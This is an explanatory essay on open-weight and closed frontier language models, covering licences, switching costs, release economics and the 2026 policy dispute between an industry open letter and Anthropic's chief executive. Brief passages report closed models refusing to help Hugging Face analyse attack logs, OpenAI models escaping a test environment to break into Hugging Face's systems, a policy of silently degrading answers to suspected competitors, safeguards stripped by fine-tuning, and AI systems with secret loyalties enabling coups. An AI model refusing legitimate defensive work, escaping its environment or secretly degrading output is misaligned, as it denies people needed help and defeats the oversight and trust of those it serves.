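# Vendor lock-in and open-weight release as questions of safety and competition for frontier language models

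## What open weights, licences and lock-in are

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. The organisation that trains a model is its developer. Some developers keep the weights on machines they control or authorise, and sell access over the internet. These models are called closed. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run.

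The choice between open and closed weights matters for safety because a developer can monitor, restrict and switch off a closed model, but not a copy of an open one on somebody else's computer. It matters for competition because a business that builds on a closed model depends on one firm to set the price and keep supplying the model. This dependence is vendor lock-in when the switching cost, which is the money, time and quality the business would lose by leaving, is greater than what it would save with a better offer elsewhere.

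### What a copy of the weights is good for

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That spending produces a file of weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), more than most laptops can store.

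Anyone who has the weights file can run the model if they have the right machines. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call weights alone "inert", and only people with money, computing power and engineers can run a large model. Estimates of what K3 needs range from eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with more for heavy traffic, to 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single chip. Models of that size let a bank keep customer data in its own building, as PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* describes. Anyone is allowed to run the largest open-weight models, but not everyone has the means, and most users rent them from a firm with the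 right machines.

Anyone who holds the weights can also inspect the model. Researchers can trace how the network processes a question, or run as many test questions as they like without the developer watching. Bengio and colleagues expect this to reveal more flaws, but they add that this is not guaranteed and that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The weights also do not reveal the training data or the decisions behind them. Tan and colleagues stress that outsiders can therefore observe what a model does but cannot verify the developer's safety claims or fully explain the model's behaviour.

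People can also pass the model on, altered or not. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, held more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025. Many models there are derived from a few families. According to the newsletter Technically, which cites a project that tracks open models, 70% of new derivative models are built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The share built on Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to around 10% between late 2023 and March 2026.

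### Fine-tuning, distillation and recall

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. For example, a hospital might collect a few thousand clinical notes with the summaries its doctors want, then train the model briefly on them so that its weights shift towards producing such summaries. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. People have used fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages and legal drafting. They can also use it to remove safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Filters and monitoring are separate software, so someone who runs a private copy can leave them out. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, and fine-tuning can undo it, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting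 it for a harmless purpose.

In distillation, an engineer collects one model's answers to many questions and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model has its own weights but gains some of the first one's ability. This requires no access to the first model's weights, so even a closed model can be partly copied as long as customers can query it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic calls unauthorised training on the outputs of its Claude models illicit and has set up defences against it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

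Developers cannot recall weights once they are published. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file still has it and can post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a fix onto existing copies. Anthropic can fix a flaw in a closed model by changing the version that every customer uses, whereas Moonshot can only publish a corrected version of K3 and hope that people install it. Özcan and colleagues write of "no undo button". An assessment of a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, is therefore of little use unless it is done before publication. The same permanence protects customers, because no developer can take away a model they already have.

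### Licences and the range of release options

A developer's licence sets out what others may do with a model's weights. Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache mostly cover copying, changing and redistributing, and let users decide what to use the software for. Several AI developers have written their own licences, with conditions on who may use the model or for what. Moonshot's licence for K3, for instance, requires large firms that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement. A developer can enforce a licence only against people it can find and sue. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. For a closed model, the terms of service set the conditions of use, and the developer can enforce them by closing the customer's account.

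Secrecy and full publication are the ends of a range:

| Option | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | An unreleased Claude model at Anthropic |
| Hosted access | Send requests to machines that the developer controls or authorises | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Open weights | Download, run, change and share the model under a standard permissive licence | Inkling-Small |
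| Open weights with use restrictions | The same, within conditions on certain users or uses | Kimi K3 |
| Fully open | All of this, and also study or repeat the training, because data and code are public | Switzerland's public national model |

Developers can make substantial use of a model before releasing it. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that Anthropic used its unreleased model for 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, a job that Fable 5.2 later finished in 30 hours. Hosted access also varies. Some developers offer only an app, others accept requests from customers' software through an API (a programming interface), and some let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's machines. Developers can also give different customers different access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude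 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered as Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos, which is for organisations that apply and pass the company's checks.

Only the last row of the table comes near to "open source" as programmers use the term. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the accepted definition for software, published a definition for AI that rests on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms real the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. (Data that the developer cannot lawfully share needs a full description,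 not publication.)

Open-weight models usually fall short of this, either in the licence or in what the developer holds back. K3's separate agreement for large hosts breaks the first freedom. Llama has a restrictive licence and was released without its training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information on data that the Initiative requires. Such a release is possible, since a public consortium trained the Swiss model on public supercomputers and released it with its data and training code. Access to the source code of traditional software meant access to its blueprint, whereas open weights provide only what Tan and colleagues call "the finished artifact".

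Journalists often blur the terms. Lv (2026) describes K3's licence as a modified MIT licence in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Willison, who quotes the licence text, notes that Moonshot dropped the "modified MIT" label with K3 and consistently uses "open weight" in its own materials.

### Changing host and changing model

Every use of a model involves a developer, a host and a customer. The host runs the model on its own machines, and may also be the developer or the customer. Anthropic hosts Fable 5.2 itself, but customers can also buy access from Amazon, Google or Microsoft (2026), which put the model on sale the day it came out. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is both host and customer.

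K3 shows how quickly other hosts can appear once a model's weights are out. Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and within three days had stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the weights on 27 July. Willison found seven providers offering K3 that same day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

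A dissatisfied customer can do one of two things, and the costs are very different.

Changing host means buying the same model from someone else. Because the weights stay the same, the answers should be much the same, though hosts can differ in how they compress or configure a model. The customer's prompts and the software around the model mostly carry over. The customer still needs to agree a new contract, check speed and data protection, and make a small change to the software.

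A customer who changes models moves to different weights, so instructions that worked with the old model may fail with the new one. The customer has to test everything again and repeat any fine-tuning, and may end up with worse results.

Publishing a model's weights mainly makes it easier to change host. A K3 customer can switch to another host or buy machines and run the model itself, and needs Moonshot's consent only where the licence requires it. A Fable 5.2 customer can move from Microsoft to Amazon, but both sell the model by arrangement with Anthropic, so customers of both would be affected if Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic also decides when to retire the model, which will be no sooner than 9 November 2027, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

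Open weights do much less to reduce the work of changing models. Rewriting and retesting take as much work when both models are open-weight as when both are closed. The customer does gain control over timing, since it can keep the old model and any fine-tuned version it has made running until the new one is ready.

A hypothetical firm sends Fable 5.2 a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back. At Anthropic's list price of 8 dollars per million tokens in and 40 dollars per million out, it pays 16,000 dollars a month. K3 would cost 6,000 at its July price. If rewriting and retesting cost 200,000 dollars, the savings would take 20 months to cover it. A firm that expects to replace either model sooner will stay with Fable 5.2, even though K3 costs less than half as much. Moving between two hosts of K3 might take only a few days' work, so a far smaller price difference would justify it.

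Customers can also become dependent on the tools around a model, and releasing another model's weights does not reduce that dependence. According to Tan and colleagues, programmers who want a leading coding model at the cheaper subscription price usually have to use the model developer's own tool; using the same model from an open-source tool costs several times more.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smaller versions, and then released no other open-weight language model for six years. Staged release now more often means giving selected users access first and publishing the weights later.

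Meta became the best-known publisher of weights with its Llama models, from 2023. The early models were well behind OpenAI's. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the largest Llama 2 model scored 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama remained the most prominent open-weight family until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first such model only four months earlier. Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20% within days, and Chinese companies hurried to build R1 into their products, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). OpenAI returned to open weights that August with gpt-oss, in two sizes. By late 2025 Alibaba's Qwen was the leading open family, although Alibaba did not release the weights of its largest Qwen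 model. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026.

On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points on an index for comparing models over time, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Its main closed rival is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was the best American one with 323. Kimi was about three months behind the closed models on sale, and Ergo about six. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

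## The case for release and the case against it

The debut of Kimi K3 made open weights a policy question in Washington. The Trump administration then considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that officials accuse of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Two documents from late July 2026 contain most of the arguments that followed. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, technology companies urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic responded on 27 July with *Our position on open-weights models*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

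### Who signed and what they sell

Twenty-five companies signed on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, still without Anthropic.

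What a company sells is a fair guide to its position, but it did not determine who signed the letter. Most signatories sell something used alongside models, or buy models themselves. Nvidia and AMD make the chips that every model needs, whoever trained it. Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines and host models from many developers. Together AI and Fireworks AI make most of their money hosting open-weight models. Uber, Siemens and Spotify are customers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google depend on selling access to closed models. Two of the three still signed. Shortly before the letter came out, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

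### The case for release

The signatories make six claims for open weights, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

Open weights widen access by letting a startup or a university build on an advanced model without paying to train one. Such organisations can also use a small specialised model for routine work and keep a more expensive model for problems that need it.

Open weights increase rivalry, because many firms can adapt and sell the same model. The signatories expect competition among developers and also among cloud firms, chipmakers and application makers. K3's first day brought only modest price competition, since most hosts matched Moonshot's price.

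One argument for release is that open weights reduce lock-in by giving customers control over their data, where a model runs and whatever they have trained into it. The argument is stronger for customers who want to change hosts than for those who want to change models.

Open-weight models help defenders. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. Supporters of open release can point to an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, and its staff turned to open models that they could run themselves. The safeguards on a closed model can therefore obstruct a defender. But a developer could solve that problem by giving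 vetted defenders a less restricted closed model, and one incident cannot show whether defenders gain more from open release than attackers do.

Open weights let many outside researchers look for flaws and build safeguards, much as programmers do with open-source software. Konwinski summarizes this argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* as "Safety is error correction". The comparison with software is weaker when the user is hostile. A company that runs a faulty web server wants the repair because the company is the likely victim, but someone who runs a language model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version. Scrutiny helps honest users of an open-weight model and helps developers build the next one, but it does little about a hostile user's copy.

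Finally, the signatories argue that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Outsiders may not notice when a closed model goes wrong, and one breach or outage can affect every customer. That summer, a dispute over a security flaw led to US export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they hold that prohibition is the wrong response. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes the same concession. He argues that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and that an American ban would not remove the copies people already have. People in other countries would go on downloading the models, and the United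 States would have less influence over their safety. He would rather have American developers publish models with the dangerous capabilities removed, or with safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. His argument therefore depends on engineers finding methods that survive fine-tuning.

### The case against release

Amodei's reply is narrower than commonly thought. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear, which is unrelated to publishing weights, is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than any American one and use them for military supremacy or repression. A model trained in secret for the Chinese army would serve those purposes better than a published one.

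Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (roughly, that they will pursue aims their makers did not intend). He argues that open-weight models may be riskier here because guardrails are very hard to apply to them and nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. These problems compound, because a developer that overlooks a danger before publication can neither notice the misuse nor respond to it. Amodei made this point to a Senate subcommittee as early as July 2023, when he said of an uncontrolled release, "It's entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. He added that the open models of the day posed fairly limited risks.

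His fourth claim is that attackers may gain faster than defenders, and biology is his main example. In computer security the two sides use similar skills, and a model that finds a flaw in a program can often help to repair it within days. But Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Giving the same model to every vaccine researcher would not close the gap if the slow steps are trials, manufacturing and delivery. The argument applies only to models capable of giving attackers such help, and Amodei does not claim otherwise.

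### Where the two documents agree and where they clash

Neither side wants to ban open-weight models as a category. Amodei accepts that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

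Both documents call for targeted legal and commercial measures on distillation, but they differ in emphasis. The signatories want to protect distillation as an ordinary technique and deal separately with unlawful extraction, while Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

The unresolved dispute is about safety. Amodei rejects what he describes as the signatories' view that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories' actual claims were weaker. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that open models broaden defensive capability, which could be true even if open models broaden offensive capability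 more.

A deeper disagreement is over who has to prove what, and when. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is often reasonable when a maker can recall its product after the first bad reports, but no one can recall published weights. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger, at least for harms as large as a pandemic. For smaller harms, the signatories can fairly answer that a precautionary rule also harms the people it keeps from getting the model.

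Amodei makes three requests of the government:

- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling;
- deter industrial-scale distillation;
- require safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models exempt.

He adds that the testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might join because biological weapons threaten it too.

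How close the third request comes to a ban depends on what happens when a model fails testing. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The same test could then produce different results for two equally capable models, because testers would judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place but would have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do once somebody has removed its safeguards. If safeguards remain easy to remove, a neutral testing law would limit how capable open-weight models can be, while closed models could exceed that limit. That may be the right policy, but it is more restrictive than the phrase "no ban" suggests, which explains why Amodei's post does not fully resolve the signatories' worry about "premature restrictions."

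### Concentrated capability as a danger in itself

The signatories treat concentration mostly as a problem for markets and security, but other writers see a political danger. Rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI obedient to a dictator could replace these people, so their refusal would no longer matter. Insiders could plant hidden instructions in the systems that control an automated army, or an enemy could take over those systems through a cyberattack. A company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent, for instance by filing vast numbers of patents or shaping regulation. In the extreme case, one country, company or person would hold almost all power.

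Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) identify three dangers in AI-enabled coups: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the capabilities that help in seizing power. Open weights reduce exclusive access if the published models are close to the best ones and other people have the computers to run them. They also give researchers a better chance of finding a secret loyalty, though no guarantee. They do nothing to prevent loyalty to a single leader and may make that danger worse, because a general planning a coup could use army computers to train away an open-weight model's refusals, whereas the developer of a closed model could cut off his access.

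Control over access to models can also matter when no one is planning a coup. Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, a software company that signed the letter, describes a policy that allowed Anthropic to silently degrade its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make", and he warns of a "permissioned frontier" where a few firms decide who may do advanced research. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that governments could similarly interfere with people's access to information if they controlled which models were available.

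In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei accepted that AI concentrates power and called this a structural feature of the technology, since the strongest models need the most computing power. He wrote that open weights help somewhat but mainly shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He proposed institutions that bind the companies, and compared them with courts, which he said can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Konwinski also thinks publishing weights is not enough. He does not want "openness at all costs", and proposes a public research commons with computing power on the scale of the leading laboratories.

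The main reply to the argument from concentration is that spreading a dangerous capability does not make it safe. If a capability lets one person start a pandemic, and each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a pandemic that year is about 0.5% with five holders and over 99% with 5,000. Having the capability does not help the other holders prevent the pandemic. A seizure of power differs because other holders can resist it, and it is less likely to succeed when there are more of them.

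Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, describes the choice as one between Amodei's belief that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute" and his own that it is "too powerful to centralize". Both could be right about different capabilities, but a general-purpose model has many, and a developer who publishes its weights releases them all together. One intermediate option is hosted access for several independent institutions, including ones that check the government. This gives more people a capability without giving it to everyone, but the developer can still cut the institutions off.

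### Regulatory capture and the interests on both sides

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends rules meant to protect the public so that they protect the industry. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Under the alleged strategy, frightening talk leads to strict rules that are expensive to follow, and startups and open-weight developers drop out while Anthropic can afford to comply. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI at Meta, made the charge more personal in November 2026, writing that Amodei had exaggerated dangers since GPT-2 in order to make open models illegal and stay in control.

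Anthropic has a commercial interest at stake. Axios observes that if open models win, AI becomes more like a commodity, which puts pressure on closed developers' margins. Amodei says that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, though he denies that this was ever his aim.

In his defence, Amodei points to what Anthropic has supported. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, exempts companies below a threshold of 500 million dollars, and the federal testing he favours would be lighter for models behind the frontier. These exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small startups, but a weaker one in the case of Moonshot. The open-weight developers that threaten Anthropic's prices are the ones close to the frontier, and Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they get there. Such testing would serve both safety and Anthropic's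 commercial interests, so his support for it doesn't show which of the two motivates him.

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is somewhat more informative, because the company accepted a commercial disadvantage. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models, and *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that it delayed training its next flagship by at least six weeks. A firm that cared only about market share would be unlikely to volunteer for that. But Amodei asked in the same essay for a law that would also bind his rivals, which would make the delay much less of a disadvantage for Anthropic.

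Supporters of openness have interests of their own. Wider use of open-weight models would raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia, as Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) notes, and a host can earn money from a model that somebody else paid to train. Nvidia's interest in selling chips also conflicts with Amodei's first request. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models and opposed some of the export controls on chips in a statement to a select committee in Washington, as Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* describes. Those controls would slow the Chinese developers that undercut Anthropic. Startups benefit from cheap models too, and more than 200 of them sent the government a separate letter on 22 July warning that restrictions could create a monopoly among AI giants, according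 to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

A company's commercial interest in a position doesn't show whether the position is right. Published weights are just as hard to recall whether Anthropic gains or loses from that fact, and a bank with its own copy of a model keeps it whatever Nvidia earns. An interest is a reason to give less weight to a company's unsupported assurances and to look for what it has left out. The open letter gives no figures for any of its six claims. Admissions that hurt the speaker, such as the signatories' statement that modified models are hard to trace, deserve more trust, as does testimony from people with no model or chip to sell. For example, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

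### Evidence that would test each claim

Both sides accept that developers cannot recall weights once they are released, so that claim needs no further testing. The other claims need quite different kinds of evidence. Formal models of release can show which quantities matter most, but researchers still have to measure them. Claims about coups and pandemics are the hardest to test, because nobody can run the experiment and people need the evidence before such an event happens.

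| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access | Usage records that show who runs these models, and what they would have used otherwise |
| They increase rivalry | Prices and market shares before and after a release |
| They reduce lock-in | Experiments that measure the cost of changing host and of changing model; surveys of customers who stayed |
| They help defenders more than attackers | Exercises that give both sides the same model; reports of real attacks |
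| Outside scrutiny makes models safer | Counts of flaws that outsiders found in open and closed models, and of running copies that received the fix |
| They remove single points of failure | Case reports of outages and withdrawals, with the time customers took to recover |
| Users can remove safeguards | Attempts to strip them out, with the cost and the abilities that remain |
| Lack of monitoring adds danger | Records of misuse that closed developers detected and stopped |
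| Attackers gain faster in biology | Supervised trials of novices with and without a model, on harmless stand-in tasks; estimates of how long countermeasures take |
| Bans achieve little because substitutes exist | Capability gaps between the restricted models and the best ones still available |
| Concentrated capability invites seizures of power | Capability gaps between the leader and everyone else; the history of coups; scenario exercises |

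## Economic theory of lock-in and of giving weights away

Economists developed most of the theory of switching costs in the 1980s, with markets such as bank accounts and computers in mind. The theory explains why suppliers compete hard for new customers and then overcharge old ones, and a customer can use it to work out how high its supplier could push the price. Economists have only recently begun to ask why a company would give away an expensive language model, and their answers are less settled.

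### Bargains first, high prices later

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) starts with two identical firms, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs a firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the customer must pay s to change firms. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under c₂ + s, because its rival cannot charge less than c₂ without losing money and the customer would also have to pay s to switch. Both firms anticipate this profit and compete for it, which pushes the first-period price down to c₁ − s.

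The customer's early discount and later overcharge cancel out. Over both periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as it would with no switching cost. A high price for a captive customer is therefore weak evidence that the customer has lost overall. If AI markets worked this way, publishing weights would remove both the discount and the overcharge, and customers would be no better off.

Customers usually fare worse than this in real markets. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives several reasons. Firms may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts. A firm with many captive customers would rather keep its price high than cut it to win its rivals' customers, so all firms compete less aggressively (economists call this the fat-cat effect). Buyers who expect a low price to be followed by a high one respond less to discounts, which gives firms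 less reason to offer them. The pattern of prices also distorts use, as when somebody with a cheap printer and expensive ink prints too little.

A supplier can also exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality, as Farrell and Klemperer point out. The host of a language model could keep its price the same but switch to a more compressed version that gives worse answers. A contract that fixes only the price would not prevent this.

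Most theoretical models predict that switching costs raise profits and prices, but Farrell and Klemperer knew of no convincing field evidence on profits, only a supportive laboratory experiment.

Switching costs hinder large entrants more than small ones. A small entrant can succeed by serving customers who have no supplier yet, because established firms keep their prices high to profit from captive customers. An entrant that needs a large market share has to win over those captive customers, which is much harder. A new host can start with a few machines and customers, but a new developer of frontier models has to spread a huge training cost over many customers, so switching costs are a bigger obstacle for developers.

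### The most a captive customer will pay

Suppose a company runs its customer service on a closed model and plans to replace the whole system in 12 months. A rival developer offers an equally good model for 10,000 dollars a month. Switching would cost a one-time 60,000 dollars for rewriting prompts and retesting the system. The total cost of switching would be 120,000 + 60,000 = 180,000 dollars over the year, or 15,000 a month. The current supplier can therefore charge up to 15,000 dollars a month before the company would save money by switching.

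Now suppose the company uses an open-weight model, and a second host offers the same model for 10,000 dollars a month. Changing hosts costs 6,000 dollars. Leaving would cost 126,000 dollars over the year, so the current host can charge at most 10,500 dollars a month.

In general, the ceiling is the rival's monthly price plus the switching cost divided by the months remaining. With six months left, the two ceilings would be 20,000 and 11,000 dollars. The total overcharge never exceeds the switching cost, but a customer with few months left has less time to recover that cost.

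The calculation assumes equal quality and counts a dollar next year the same as a dollar today. It also assumes that the rival will not charge less than 10,000 dollars or pay part of the customer's switching costs, and that the supplier can set a price for this one customer. A supplier with a single public price list would lose new customers by charging everyone 15,000 dollars, so it would probably charge less. Measuring real switching costs requires experiments and surveys.

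### Inviting a competitor

Lock-in is a problem for suppliers too, because buyers who expect to be overcharged may never buy. Suppose a model is worth $20,000 a month to a customer for one year, costs its supplier $8,000 a month to run, and requires the customer to spend $100,000 on setup first. Together they could gain $44,000 (12 × $12,000, minus $100,000). But once the customer has paid for the setup, the supplier can charge the full $20,000 a month and leave the customer $100,000 worse off. A customer who foresees this will refuse to buy, even if the supplier sincerely promises to keep prices low.

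Second sourcing solves the problem by inviting another firm to make the same product. If the supplier licenses a second firm for 2,000 dollars a month per customer, that firm can profitably sell at just over 10,000 a month, and the original supplier cannot charge much more. The customer now gains about 20,000 dollars over the year and the supplier about 24,000. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that a monopolist can raise its own profits by committing to later competition when buyers' setup costs are large. When setup costs are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without a commitment on price, and a low introductory price may be enough. That approach can fail when setup costs are large, because the supplier might have to pay people to become customers, and some would take the money and leave.

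Publishing a model's weights creates second sources that the developer does not choose. It is also a permanent commitment, whereas a supplier can let a licensing agreement expire. But under a permissive licence, the developer does not receive the 2,000 dollars a month. It can recover some of that money by requiring large hosts to sign a separate agreement, as K3's licence does.

The commitment covers only the version the developer published. Other hosts can run Kimi K3 for as long as they like, but none can produce its successor from K3's weights alone. If Moonshot kept a later version closed, and it was worth $3,000 a month more to a customer than K3, Moonshot could charge up to $3,000 a month more than K3's hosts do. This premium would grow with each closed version. The old weights remain a fallback, but they lose value as better models appear.

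*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta published weights for its Llama models through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights in April 2026. Businesses that built on Llama can keep using it, but they have no open-weight successor from Meta. Alibaba now releases more of its models on its own service first, and some variants only there, according to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*.

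The market for computer processors shows why a supplier's ability to develop the next version matters. Grigolon and Sovinsky (2026) studied the years 2002 to 2007, when Intel made exclusive or nearly exclusive deals with PC manufacturers that might otherwise have bought from its smaller competitor AMD. They treat AMD's future "viability" as depending on its ability to invest as well as to supply. PC makers needed AMD to be able to design the next processor as well as deliver the current one. Most hosts of open-weight models can supply current models but cannot pay for a frontier training run, so they protect customers less than AMD protected PC makers.

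### Why a developer would publish

A firm may publish weights because it sells something that people use with a model, such as computing power. A customer who spends $6,000 of a $10,000 monthly AI budget on the model has $4,000 left for computing. If the model is free, the customer can spend all $10,000 on computing. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls this strategy "layer defense" and cites Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight research as an example. *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026) quotes the investor Bill Gurley on the general point: "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen."

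Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the market leader, which then has to compete with a free product. A company whose model is behind loses little by giving it away, since few people would have paid much for it. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which force pharmaceutical companies to cut the prices of old treatments and earn their money on newer ones. He expects a great many customers would move to open-weight models if the leading laboratories raised prices fivefold overnight.

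*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found a pattern that fits this. It compared major model releases by their scores on a widely used test, out of 100. When a model's lead over the best existing open model was ten points larger, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers with similar models. These are correlations, and companies with better models may differ in other ways, including how much they worry about misuse.

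A third motive is to win outside developers, whose work may improve the publisher's next model. Habibi found that research activity among language-model researchers rose significantly after Meta released the first LLaMA. In his theory, companies gain most from releasing a model if they own a substantial but not overwhelming share of the products that could use it. A small firm with few products prefers to sell access immediately, and a firm that owned nearly all the products would have enough researchers of its own. Meta falls between the two. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he wanted to build the technology into every Meta product and did not expect much revenue from LLaMA in the near term.

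Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to quantify these motives in *Competing for the Future of AI*. They collected monthly data on 95 open-weight models from five companies, from July 2023 to October 2025, and counted the developers who built on each model. They scored each model's openness from its documentation and estimated what the companies must have gained to make their choices worthwhile. Immediate benefits covered less than half the cost of openness. Later gains had to cover the rest, mainly from better future models that attract more developers.

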